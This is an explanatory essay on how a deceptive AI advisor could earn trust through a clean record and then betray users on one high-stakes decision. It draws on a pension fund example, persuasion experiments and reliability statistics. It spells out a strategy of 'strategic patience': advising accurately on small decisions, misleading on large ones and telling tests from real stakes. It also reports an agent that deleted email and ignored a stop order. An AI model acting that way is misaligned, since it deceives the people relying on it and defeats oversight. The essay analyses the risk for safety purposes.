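# How a deceptive AI advisor could exploit trust built on its track record

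## Trusting an AI advisor because it has been right before

People who use an AI advisor, a computer system that recommends decisions to a person or an institution, can seldom follow how it reaches a recommendation. They tend to judge it by how its earlier advice turned out, as they would a doctor or a stockbroker, and give it more say as the good results add up. This works well when the advisor is competent and built to help. But a system with aims of its own could give accurate advice for as long as that earned it more authority, then mislead its users once a single decision mattered enough to those aims.

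Suppose a pension fund has £2 billion to invest. For two years its trustees have asked an AI advisor small questions, such as which bonds to sell when the fund needs cash, when to buy dollars for a coming payment, and which broker's quote to accept. Each answer put about £100,000 at risk. The trustees followed 1,000 of these recommendations, and all of them turned out right. Now the trustees ask whether to put £500 million, a quarter of the fund's assets, into a private company that lends to property developers, and the advisor recommends it.

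An advisor's *track record* consists of the outcomes of its past advice that the person relying on it can see. The trustees' confidence is *track-record trust*, meaning reliance that rises and falls with that record. *Calibrated trust* matches how reliable the advisor is on the decision at hand. Track-record trust can differ from it, since 1,000 right answers about brokers and currencies may be weak evidence of the advisor's reliability on property loans. The *stakes* of a piece of advice are how much the user loses by following it if it is false. If every small recommendation had been wrong, the fund would have lost £100 million in total, a fifth of what it could lose on the big one.

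*Ground-truth feedback* means learning from a source other than the advisor whether its advice was right. The trustees had plenty of it on the small decisions, from bank statements and market prices, but they will have almost none on the loan company for years. This matters because Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people's trust followed an AI assistant's accuracy only when they received such feedback.

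### Why a good record usually deserves trust

A trustee who can't evaluate a currency model can still count how often it was right. Skill also tends to last, so an advisor that was good at buying dollars last month is probably still good at it this month.

Judging an advisor by its track record works best in forecasting, because events settle every question and nobody has to rely on the forecaster's word. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI programs ("bots") and professional forecasters put probabilities on the same questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The organisers hide the professionals' answers so that the bots cannot copy them. They then group the ten professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another, and score the teams against each other. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means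 the bots did worse.

The bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead was down to 0.26 points per question by that summer. The p-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large by luck about 93% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

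An average like this can hide differences between questions. In the spring tournament the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The bot team was ahead on numeric questions and behind on multiple-choice ones, though Metaculus cautions that there were only 21 numeric and 9 multiple-choice questions. Someone with one multiple-choice question to answer would want to know about this difference, which is not visible in the overall score.

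What the bots have matched is also partly disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a separate test, announced in July 2026 that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records). Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that the human side of the comparison came from a single exercise in 2024. Even so, the results have changed the minds of people who follow the field. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) withdrew a year-old judgment that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the leading bots, but trust based on a track record should change this way, in response to better results.

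The trustees most need a track record on the kinds of questions where the record is thinnest. For his Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the rate of common colds was to halve by 2040. They answered 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. The agreement is reassuring, but nobody can score those answers until 2040. Alexander thinks it would be foolish to doubt AI forecasters on elections and wars in the coming year, but he is much less sure about distant or strange events. When the same two systems gave odds of 1% and 2.2% for an AI arms-control treaty that his political allies are working towards, he set the numbers aside because he thought the question was probably outside what the systems were good at.

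### How users hand over control

The clearest figures on growing trust come from AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as advise on them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, which at the time asked users by default to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 or more did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still watching. They had probably switched from approving every step to stepping in when something looked wrong.

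Anthropic says the gradual rise suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", and that some of it may come from people adjusting the settings to their taste as they learn the product. Users whom the agent had let down may also have left long before their 750th session, in which case those who stayed would have been a trusting group from the start.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers about their work with Claude and interviewed 53 of them. Many described starting with simple tasks and moving on to harder ones. One compared this to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and now on the daily commute, where the engineer would "just trust that it considered all options". Yet more than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work, and people preferred to hand over tasks that were easy to check or low-stakes. That is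 fairly close to calibrated trust, though several said the boundary of what they would delegate kept moving. A year later, the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026). The two percentages measure different things, so they do not show a trend.

People hand over some decisions to an AI through inattention. Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions start with those requests switched off. The company also hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, inserted one request to run an obviously dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic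 was arguing for an automatic check to replace manual approval. Boredom would explain the drop as well as trust would. The pension fund faces a similar risk in either case, because people read a request less carefully after a long run of harmless ones.

### Deception, error, flattery and fraud

One of Alexander's reasons for relying on AI forecasters is that they are not after anyone's money and "you don't need to treat them like an adversary." That would not be true of a *deceptive advisor*, which knowingly gives misleading advice to serve an aim its user does not share. An advisor does this knowingly if it has worked out the better answer but gives a different one because of what that answer will lead to, whether or not the advisor is conscious.

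Most bad advice comes from honest error, which can look much like treachery. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave an AI agent called OpenClaw access to a real email account, with instructions to suggest deletions and wait for approval before acting. The same set-up had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. On the real one it began deleting mail, and carried on when Yue told it to stop. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the real inbox was much larger, and that the rule about waiting seems to have been lost when the agent compressed all that mail to fit its working memory. A betrayal would look the same from outside, with good conduct while little was at risk and damage once the stakes were higher. But the deletions served no hidden aim, and a test on a larger inbox would probably have exposed the fault,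 whereas a deceptive advisor would pass such a test if it recognised it as one.

Flattery is advice adjusted to fit what the user already thinks. A trustee can test for it by asking the same question twice, once sounding keen on the loan company and once sounding doubtful, and checking whether the advice changes. A deceptive advisor would push towards the same result both times. It might well use flattery to do so, since Jones and colleagues found that flattering the listener was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion in their experiments.

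Human swindlers can also use AI as a tool. For instance, a fund manager might pay to have the advisor recommend the manager's own fund. Jones and colleagues distinguish such deliberate misuse from faults in training that leave a system pursuing goals its user does not share. The trustees could lose the same amount either way. But in the swindler's case, investigators can trace the person who wanted the money, a court can punish that person, and the AI itself has no aim to hide.

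### How good advice could make betrayal pay

The worry is that a good track record gives a deceptive advisor more to gain from *betrayal*, which means using the trust it has earned against the user. As the pension fund's advisor gives good advice, the trustees stop double-checking it and bring it larger questions, so its advice determines where more money goes. If it had cheated on its twelfth decision, it could have gained at most £100,000, and the trustees might have dropped it. By waiting until the 1,001st, it has £500 million within reach. Giving good advice now because a betrayal will be worth more later is called *strategic patience*. Until the betrayal, the deceptive advisor's advice and track record are as good as an honest advisor's.

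An AI advisor can gain authority over decisions without anyone formally granting it. In a randomised trial by Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts made 86% of their choices in line with the option researchers had set their AI agent to favour.

Trust also lets a deceiver get by with a smaller lie. Research on advice has typically treated advisors as passive, as Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, point out. Their model has an advisor that chooses its recommendation so as to bring the user's final decision as close as possible to a target. The target may be the truth or something else. In the simplest case, where the user consults nobody else, the user averages two numbers:

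final estimate = (own estimate + *w* × advisor's figure) ÷ (1 + *w*)

Here *w* is the weight of the user's trust in the advisor relative to the user's own opinion. To land the final estimate exactly on its target, the advisor has to name this figure:

advisor's figure = target + (target − own estimate) ÷ *w*

Suppose the trustees think the stake in the loan company is worth £400 million, and the advisor wants them to settle on the £500 million asking price. If they trust it only as much as themselves (*w* = 1), it has to claim the stake is worth £600 million, which might prompt somebody to check. If 1,000 good results have raised *w* to 10, a claim of £510 million is enough. The model leaves out suspicion, since its users treat each recommendation as honest but imprecise and never ask what the advisor might want. That is a strong assumption about people in general, but a fair one about trustees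 whose advisor has never let them down.

The idea that an AI might behave well in order to be trusted predates today's language models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called it the "treacherous turn" in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom was responding to a proposal for making powerful AI safe by watching a system in a closed environment and releasing it if it cooperated. Bostrom argued that a sufficiently intelligent system with hostile aims has the same reason to cooperate as a friendly one, since cooperating gets it released. Bostrom also imagined years in which driverless cars and other machines had fewer accidents as they became more intelligent, leading people to believe that smarter systems were safer. That pattern would hold until a system was intelligent enough to use good behaviour to gain trust.

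In Bostrom's thought experiment, the AI behaves well until it is too strong for anyone to stop. The pension fund's advisor would need far less power, because it would only have to wait for a question with high enough stakes from people who will act on its answer. The thought experiment is about what good behaviour can prove, and is not evidence that any existing system has such aims.

### What the worry depends on

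Three conditions would all have to hold. The first is that the advisor has a hidden aim. Developers train their systems to be helpful, which is some reason to think the advisor has no such aim, but they judge the training largely by how the systems behave, so they are partly in the same position as the trustees. Researchers have caught models misleading people in tests, though lying in a test is very different from keeping up a plan over 1,000 decisions.

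The advisor would also need to be able to wait, because if it cheated early, the trustees would find out after losing about £100,000. Waiting does not strictly require memory, so even software that starts each conversation with no memory of the last, and that its maker may replace within months, might be able to do it. A system that followed the rule "advise well on small sums and mislead on very large ones" would build a spotless record without keeping track of it. But it would need some way to tell a real £500 million decision from a test designed to look like one.

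Finally, the user must be unable to check the advice before acting on it. If the trustees could get a reliable independent valuation of the loan company within a week, they could catch the lie before any money moved, whatever the advisor's aims. From later feedback, they could only learn what they had lost. In their case, the company itself will supply the accounts, and the first large loans fall due in seven years.

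## How people adjust their trust to an advisor's record

Being right helps a deceptive advisor only if people rely on it more as a result. Psychologists study how people use advice with an experiment they call the judge-advisor system. A participant (the judge) estimates something, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an advisor's estimate and gives a final answer. The researchers work out how far the judge moved towards the advice:

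weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it outright. The average of two independent, well-meant estimates is usually more accurate than either one alone, so a weight of about 0.5 would be sensible. Most people move less than that. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. Judges moved 32% of the way towards advisors described in ways that suggested poor advice, 37% towards those described neutrally and 48% towards those who sounded expert. The pension trustees in the example, who gave their advisor ten times the weight of their own opinion, would have moved 91% of the way, which implies far more trust than these judges gave to advisors who sounded expert.

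People also learn from experience how much to trust an advisor. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that they form an opinion of an advisor quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 89 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with help from seven artificial advisors of differing skill. The participants saw the right answer after every trial and relied more on the better advisors. But they still gave their own judgment too much weight, even when the researchers told them how accurate each advisor was.

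People can sometimes judge an advisor without ever learning the right answers. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, showed participants two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds and asked which held more. Half the participants never found out whether they were right, yet they still gave more weight to the more accurate advisors. Pescetelli and Yeung think they did it by noticing who agreed with them, especially when they felt sure. If a participant is right with probability *a*, an advisor is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, the two will agree this often:

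chance of agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90%-accurate advisor on 66% of questions, and with a 60%-accurate one on 54%. Agreement is therefore a usable but weak clue to an advisor's accuracy. It misleads people when the advisor shares their mistakes, and an advisor that repeats what the user thinks will agree every time. *Psychology of advisor choice* points out that people may also just enjoy agreement when it doesn't make them less accurate. Whether people treat agreement as a clue or just enjoy it, a deceptive advisor could gain their trust on questions they can't check without being right about them.

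### Four correct answers and a falsehood

The advisors in those studies gave only an answer, whereas an AI advisor can also argue for its recommendation and reply to objections. The four experiments by Jones and colleagues allowed for this. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. For one question, they had to say whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when somebody drops a rock from a canoe into the pool. The questions were hard, and participants got about half of them right.

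Participants then discussed five of the questions by text message with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again after each conversation. The researchers told the advisor which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's own answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Some participants therefore received four correct recommendations followed by a false one.

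In the first experiment, 123 psychology students talked with an advisor that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, the advisor persuaded 95% of participants if it had been right every time before, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. About 40% would have switched answers by chance, because the researchers had picked questions on which people were very unsure. An advisor with a perfect record argued for a false claim in 24 of these final conversations, and 23 of the participants accepted it. With so few cases, the true rate could be as low as about 80%, but participants accepted false claims no less often than true ones.

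The advisor had a harder task in Experiment 3. Each of 420 students faced a final question that they had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly assigned whether students saw the correct answers along the way, and whether they had a conversation with the advisor or got only a one-line hint naming an answer. The table shows the share of students who abandoned their correct answer.

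| Advice and earlier record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right before | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong before | 21% | 48% |
| Hint, always right before | 25% | 19% |
| Hint, always wrong before | 6% | 16% |

Argument clearly matters, since the hints persuaded far fewer people. The most useful comparison for understanding a deceptive advisor is between two groups whose advisor had been right four times out of four. The figure was 67% in the group that had seen this record confirmed and 38% in the group that had not. Jones and colleagues do not test this difference, but with around 50 people in each group it is unlikely to be due to chance. Feedback protected people from an advisor that was always wrong, but it also made them easier to mislead once an advisor had been right every time.

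### Trust without feedback

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. In the final conversation, the advisor persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time, and 89% if it had always been wrong.

During the first four conversations, when the advisor disagreed with participants, they gave in to the accurate advisor 83% of the time and to the inaccurate one 53% of the time. Afterwards they also rated the accurate advisor as wrong less often. But these differences did not affect how much they relied on the advisor in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough of their own answers to keep them, but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

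The design also removed the clue that Pescetelli and Yeung's participants seem to have used, which was how often an advisor agreed with them. Every advisor agreed with the participant in exactly two of the first four conversations, however accurate it was. Outside the laboratory people would have that clue, and it could help or mislead them. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites earlier work by Lu and Yin, which found that people with little feedback on an AI model fall back on rules of thumb, and notes that these can lead them to trust the model too little or too much.

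Participants relied heavily on the advisor from the first conversation, although the researchers had expected them to be wary at first and to relax as it proved itself. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems is "lost rather than gained". This is a problem for the idea of strategic patience, because an advisor that people believe at once has less reason to spend years earning their confidence.

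The size of the problem probably depends on the question. Where participants knew little, nearly all of them gave in whether or not the advisor had a confirmed record, so a record could add little. When they were confident and correct, the advisor succeeded much more often if its record was confirmed. Most boards would also demand some evidence of reliability before trusting an advisor with £500 million, whatever their members would accept in casual conversation.

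### AI advisors compared with human ones

For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online and kept data from 386 of them. Some acted as advisors, while others talked to GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. Across all five conversations, people agreed with the AI advisor 83% of the time and with the human advisors 65% of the time.

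An advisor's record made a clear difference only for the AI. In the final conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the AI's gap seems to come from errors making it less persuasive. The AI persuaded 74% of participants in a first conversation, before it had any record, compared with 90% in the final conversation after a perfect record, but this rise was not statistically significant when the researchers made the comparison a second way.

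The human advisors were members of the public defending answers the researchers had assigned them, and many did not understand why the correct ones were right. Even when arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One supported a correct answer by saying that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Participants could therefore doubt that an advisor knew anything, even after seeing that the advisor had been right. They might have given a human specialist with the same record as much credit as they gave the AI.

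GPT-5 also followed its instructions more consistently than GPT-4.5. On the questions that Experiment 4 used, GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of the conversations in which it had to defend a falsehood. GPT-5 did not concede in any of its 702 conversations.

Participants were poor at working out why an advisor had been wrong. In the first experiment, they rated two explanations on a seven-point scale: that the advisor had made errors, and that somebody had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. Every wrong answer was deliberate, but the average ratings for the advisor that was always wrong were 5.7 for error and 5.9 for intent. For the advisor that was right half the time, both were 4.9. A user who lost money to a deceptive advisor might therefore blame an error and keep using it.

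Participants who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate answers at the start, but they were no harder to persuade. People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking resisted persuasion slightly better.

These experiments measure how easily people can be misled, not whether an AI would choose to mislead them, because the researchers ordered the deception. They were also short. Conversations in the first experiment averaged 1.2 minutes, and four correct answers in one sitting are a much shorter track record than 1,000 over two years. Participants earned nothing for being right, so they had less reason to be careful than a pension trustee would. The first two experiments, but not the third and fourth, used the questions on which people were easiest to sway. However, the results may understate the danger in other respects, because both models are more than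 a year old and neither could choose when to deceive or which falsehood to tell, as a patient deceiver would.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A much longer experiment seems at first to point the other way. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone). It did so at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these groups had a single conversation with a different chatbot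 that openly argued against each person's view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, and the true effect on that measure could be zero. The one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a fuller scale of three questions the covert effect was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.034 standard deviations compared with 0.36. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.)

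One reason is that the covert chatbot rarely brought up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economics news and suggested topics to create openings. The estimated effect on people who did receive the argument was also small, at 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert chatbot typically wrote 54 words on the subject when it came up, whereas the open one wrote 212. People who received more of these asides were no more persuaded than people who received fewer.

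Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it, but their trust ratings did not fall.

The findings of Velez and colleagues are compatible with those of Jones and colleagues because covert steering and betrayal are different tasks. The covert chatbot had to bring up, in passing, a subject that people had not asked about and shift a political opinion they already held. An advisor that betrays its user answers a question the user has just asked, at whatever length the user wants. It needs the user to act only once, so it does not matter if the user changes their mind a month later. Its advice before the betrayal is honest, so there is no slant to notice.

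A smaller test by Velez and colleagues falls between the two cases. In the third week of ordinary use, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the eight covert weeks did, and some of the effect remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the topics differed, but the result suggests that a familiar assistant with a hidden slant on a topic can shift people's opinions when they come to it to discuss that topic.

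Neither study shows how much months of good service would increase the effect of one piece of bad advice. The open conversation that moved people by 21 points was with a chatbot they had never used before, so its effect did not depend on a track record. Trust in the familiar chatbot rose over its four ordinary weeks from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. People who trusted it more at the start moved further under covert persuasion, by 0.060 standard deviations compared with 0.021, but that difference could be chance. To measure the effect of betrayal directly, researchers would need an assistant to serve people honestly for months and then mislead them about something they cared about, which few ethics boards would approve.

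### Where the feedback runs out

Track-record trust comes closest to calibrated trust when people quickly find out whether the advice was correct on decisions like the one they now face. A programmer who asks for a short piece of code can run it within seconds, and the pension trustees had similar feedback on their small decisions. If an advisor makes honest mistakes here, its users will find out and rely on it less. However, users cannot tell from this feedback that an advisor plans to behave differently next time. In Experiment 3, the participants who had watched the advisor succeed gave up their correct answers most often.

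People do not always rely less on an advisor after seeing it make mistakes. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system more over time although they recognised its imperfections. Ethnographic research in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) found that people who had made chatbots part of their daily lives kept using them despite errors because they felt able to do more with them. They may have been right to do so if the errors did little harm, but people who keep using an advisor for its convenience are no longer testing whether it is reliable.

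Much everyday advice comes with poor feedback or none. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult AI systems about things they don't know, which makes errors hard for them to spot. The results of financial, dietary and career advice can take years to appear. A job application or a business decision can fail for many reasons besides bad advice, so even a clear failure is weak evidence about the advisor. Someone who leaves a job on a chatbot's advice may learn how the new job turns out, but not what would have happened if they had stayed. Historical, political and personal questions may never get a definite answer. Yet people act on such advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants reported following an AI's suggestions about their health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes.

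## What a record without failures proves

The pension trustees have better evidence than most users, because they could check all 1,000 of the advisor's small recommendations. The clean record is good evidence that the advisor seldom makes honest mistakes on such decisions, but it may be no evidence that the advisor is honest.

### The rule of three

Suppose first that the advisor is honest, and that it has the same small chance *f* of being wrong on every decision, whatever happened on the others. Its chance of getting *n* decisions right in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. An advisor that was wrong 1% of the time would get through 1,000 decisions without a mistake only about once in 23,000 attempts, so the trustees can safely rule out a failure rate of 1%. By convention, statisticians set the limit at the failure rate for which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

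(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is almost exactly −*f*, so:

*f* ≈ 3/*n*

When a record contains no failures, dividing three by the number of cases gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 clean decisions, the bound is 0.3%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and noted that it works for more than about 30 cases. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a disaster can only claim that the risk is probably below 6%.

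The best guess at the chance of an error is lower than the upper bound. Someone with no prior opinion who has seen *n* successes in *n* trials should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), according to a formula that *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applies to methods of developing software. For the trustees, the chance of an error on the next decision is then about 0.1%. If the £500 million decision were like the other 1,000, and a mistake would lose the whole sum, the expected loss would be about £500,000 using the best guess and £1.5 million using the upper bound.

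*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds can backfire when people use them to make decisions, and concludes that "it is better to be candid than conservative". If the trustees used the higher figure, 0.3%, they might reject the advisor in favour of a consultant whose failure rate they put at 0.2%, even though their best guess for the advisor was 0.1%.

### How long it takes to prove that failures are rare

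Engineers faced this problem when they began using software to control aircraft and nuclear plants. Regulators commonly ask that an airliner's critical systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this demand is reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Nobody can confirm an extremely low failure rate by testing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for more than 1.1 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, and one failure would still be too few for a good estimate.

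Littlewood and Strigini's rule of thumb is that an observer who knows only that a system has worked for some time without failing should give even odds that it will work for that long again. The trustees' record of 1,000 decisions without a mistake therefore supports only about a 50% chance of another 1,000. Anyone who wants much more confidence needs other evidence, such as a good understanding of the design. Without such evidence, engineers can arrange things so that nothing depends on one program being nearly perfect. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

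Driverless cars are a more recent case. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse than human drivers. (This is the rule of three again, with miles in place of decisions.) A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. To show that they matched the human rate of reported injuries, they would need only 3.9 million miles without an injury, or about two months. To show that they caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, they would need about 11 billion miles, or 500 years.

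By the end of June 2026, the driverless-taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel. Its cars were in about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while Waymo estimates that human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. That is strong evidence about serious crashes as a group. Deaths alone are much rarer. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had only about three over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard. Waymo collected most of this evidence while carrying passengers, which fits Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

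At their present pace of 500 decisions a year, the trustees would need 60 years without a mistake to bring the upper bound down to 1 in 10,000. They might do better with artificial tests. Butler and Finelli found one exception to their pessimism, a system that rarely has to act but that engineers can test very quickly. An AI advisor is somewhat similar. If 1,000 copies each answered one test question a minute, they would answer 3 million in about two days, and if every answer were right, the upper bound would be 1 in a million. But somebody has to know the right answers, and the test questions have to resemble the real ones.

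### When the decisions are not alike

All of these calculations treat each trial as a fair sample of what comes next. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program has a failure rate only in a particular setting, and that nobody knew how to use the rate measured in one setting to predict the rate in another. Waymo's taxis, for example, have driven in cities with almost no snow, so their record is weak evidence of how they would drive in a blizzard. The trustees face a similar problem with currency purchases and property loans.

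The advisor may also have changed. Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempt to repair a program can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the program for a long time afterwards. An AI company may replace its model several times in two years. The trustees' 1,000 results would then come from several systems, and the one now recommending the loan company may have produced only the last 200. With 200 results, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% on its failure rate.

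With an honest advisor, these gaps could work in either direction, since it might be worse or better at property loans than at currencies. Unlike an honest advisor, a deceptive one has a reason to save its mistakes for the decisions on which the trustees would lose most.

### The chance that the advisor is deceptive

To allow for deception, the trustees need a different calculation. Imagine 10,000 advisors, of which 100 are deceptive and 9,900 are honest. The trustees have one of them but don't know which kind, so the chance that theirs is deceptive starts at 1%. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real one. For simplicity, suppose that honest advisors never make mistakes and that deceptive ones give bad advice only when they betray their users. The *betrayal rate* is the chance that a deceptive advisor betrays its user on any given decision.

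After 1,000 decisions, all 9,900 honest advisors still have clean records. If the betrayal rate is 0.5% per decision, each deceptive advisor has about a 0.7% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰⁰) of not having betrayed anyone yet. On average, fewer than one of the 100 will still have a clean record, so an advisor with a clean record is almost certainly honest.

In general, let *p* be the chance that the advisor is deceptive before anyone has seen its record, *h* the betrayal rate and *n* the number of clean decisions. A deceptive advisor reaches this point with probability (1 − *h*)ⁿ and an honest one always does. By Bayes' theorem, which is the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

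chance that the advisor is deceptive = *p*(1 − *h*)ⁿ ÷ [*p*(1 − *h*)ⁿ + (1 − *p*)]

The table gives the results for *p* = 1% and *n* = 1,000.

| Betrayal rate per decision | Deceptive advisors with clean records, out of 100 | Chance that an advisor with a clean record is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | fewer than 1 | 0.007% |
| 0.1% | 37 | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 100 | 1% |

In the bottom row, deceptive advisors never betray anyone on a small decision, so the trustees can't use the 1,000 good results, or a million more, to judge whether their advisor is deceptive. Even if deceptive advisors betrayed people on 0.01% of small decisions, it would take almost 7,000 decisions without a betrayal, or 14 years, to cut the chance of deception in half.

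A track record is evidence of ability, because an incompetent advisor could not have produced it. It is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a dishonest advisor would already have betrayed its user, and that likelihood depends on what a deceiver gains by waiting. This reasoning also assumes that the results are genuine, but a deceptive advisor might be able to falsify them.

Real advisors make honest mistakes, and allowing for them can make a perfect record slightly more suspicious. If honest advisors were wrong 0.1% of the time, only 37% of them would get through 1,000 decisions without an error. If deceptive advisors made no mistakes and never betrayed anyone over small sums, a clean record would raise the chance that an advisor was deceptive from 1% to 2.7%. The chance rises only if deceptive advisors tend to be more accurate than honest ones. They might be, since a long deception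 takes some skill, but that is a guess.

When the record can't change the answer, the answer depends entirely on *p*, which the trustees have to estimate in some other way. They could look at the developer's earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini applied their (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) formula to the question of how far a company's past successes should reassure a buyer about its next product. By that formula, someone who knew only that ten models in a row had been honest would give the eleventh a 92% chance of being honest too. But the trustees could not be sure that all ten were honest, because a deceptive model that had never had a good enough opportunity would look like an honest one.

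### Small decisions and large ones

The betrayal rate could differ between decisions. The trustees told the advisor how much money was involved when they asked about the loan company, so it can easily tell this decision from the others. A deceptive advisor's betrayal rate might be zero at £100,000 and close to 100% at £500 million. The 1,000 small decisions are evidence about the rate at £100,000, but the trustees need to know the rate at £500 million.

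They should therefore worry more about deception than about honest error. Their expected loss from honest error was about £500,000. If there is a 1% chance that the advisor is deceptive, and a deceptive advisor would certainly betray them now and cost them the whole sum, their expected loss from deception is £5 million. That is ten times as much, even though 99 out of 100 such advisors are honest. Further small successes would reduce the expected loss from honest error but not the expected loss from deception.

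Evidence from large decisions would be more useful, but funds make few of them, and the results take years to come in. If the advisor had been right on all five of its earlier decisions of this size, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for such decisions would be 45%. (This figure comes from the exact equation because the rule of three is too rough for so few cases.)

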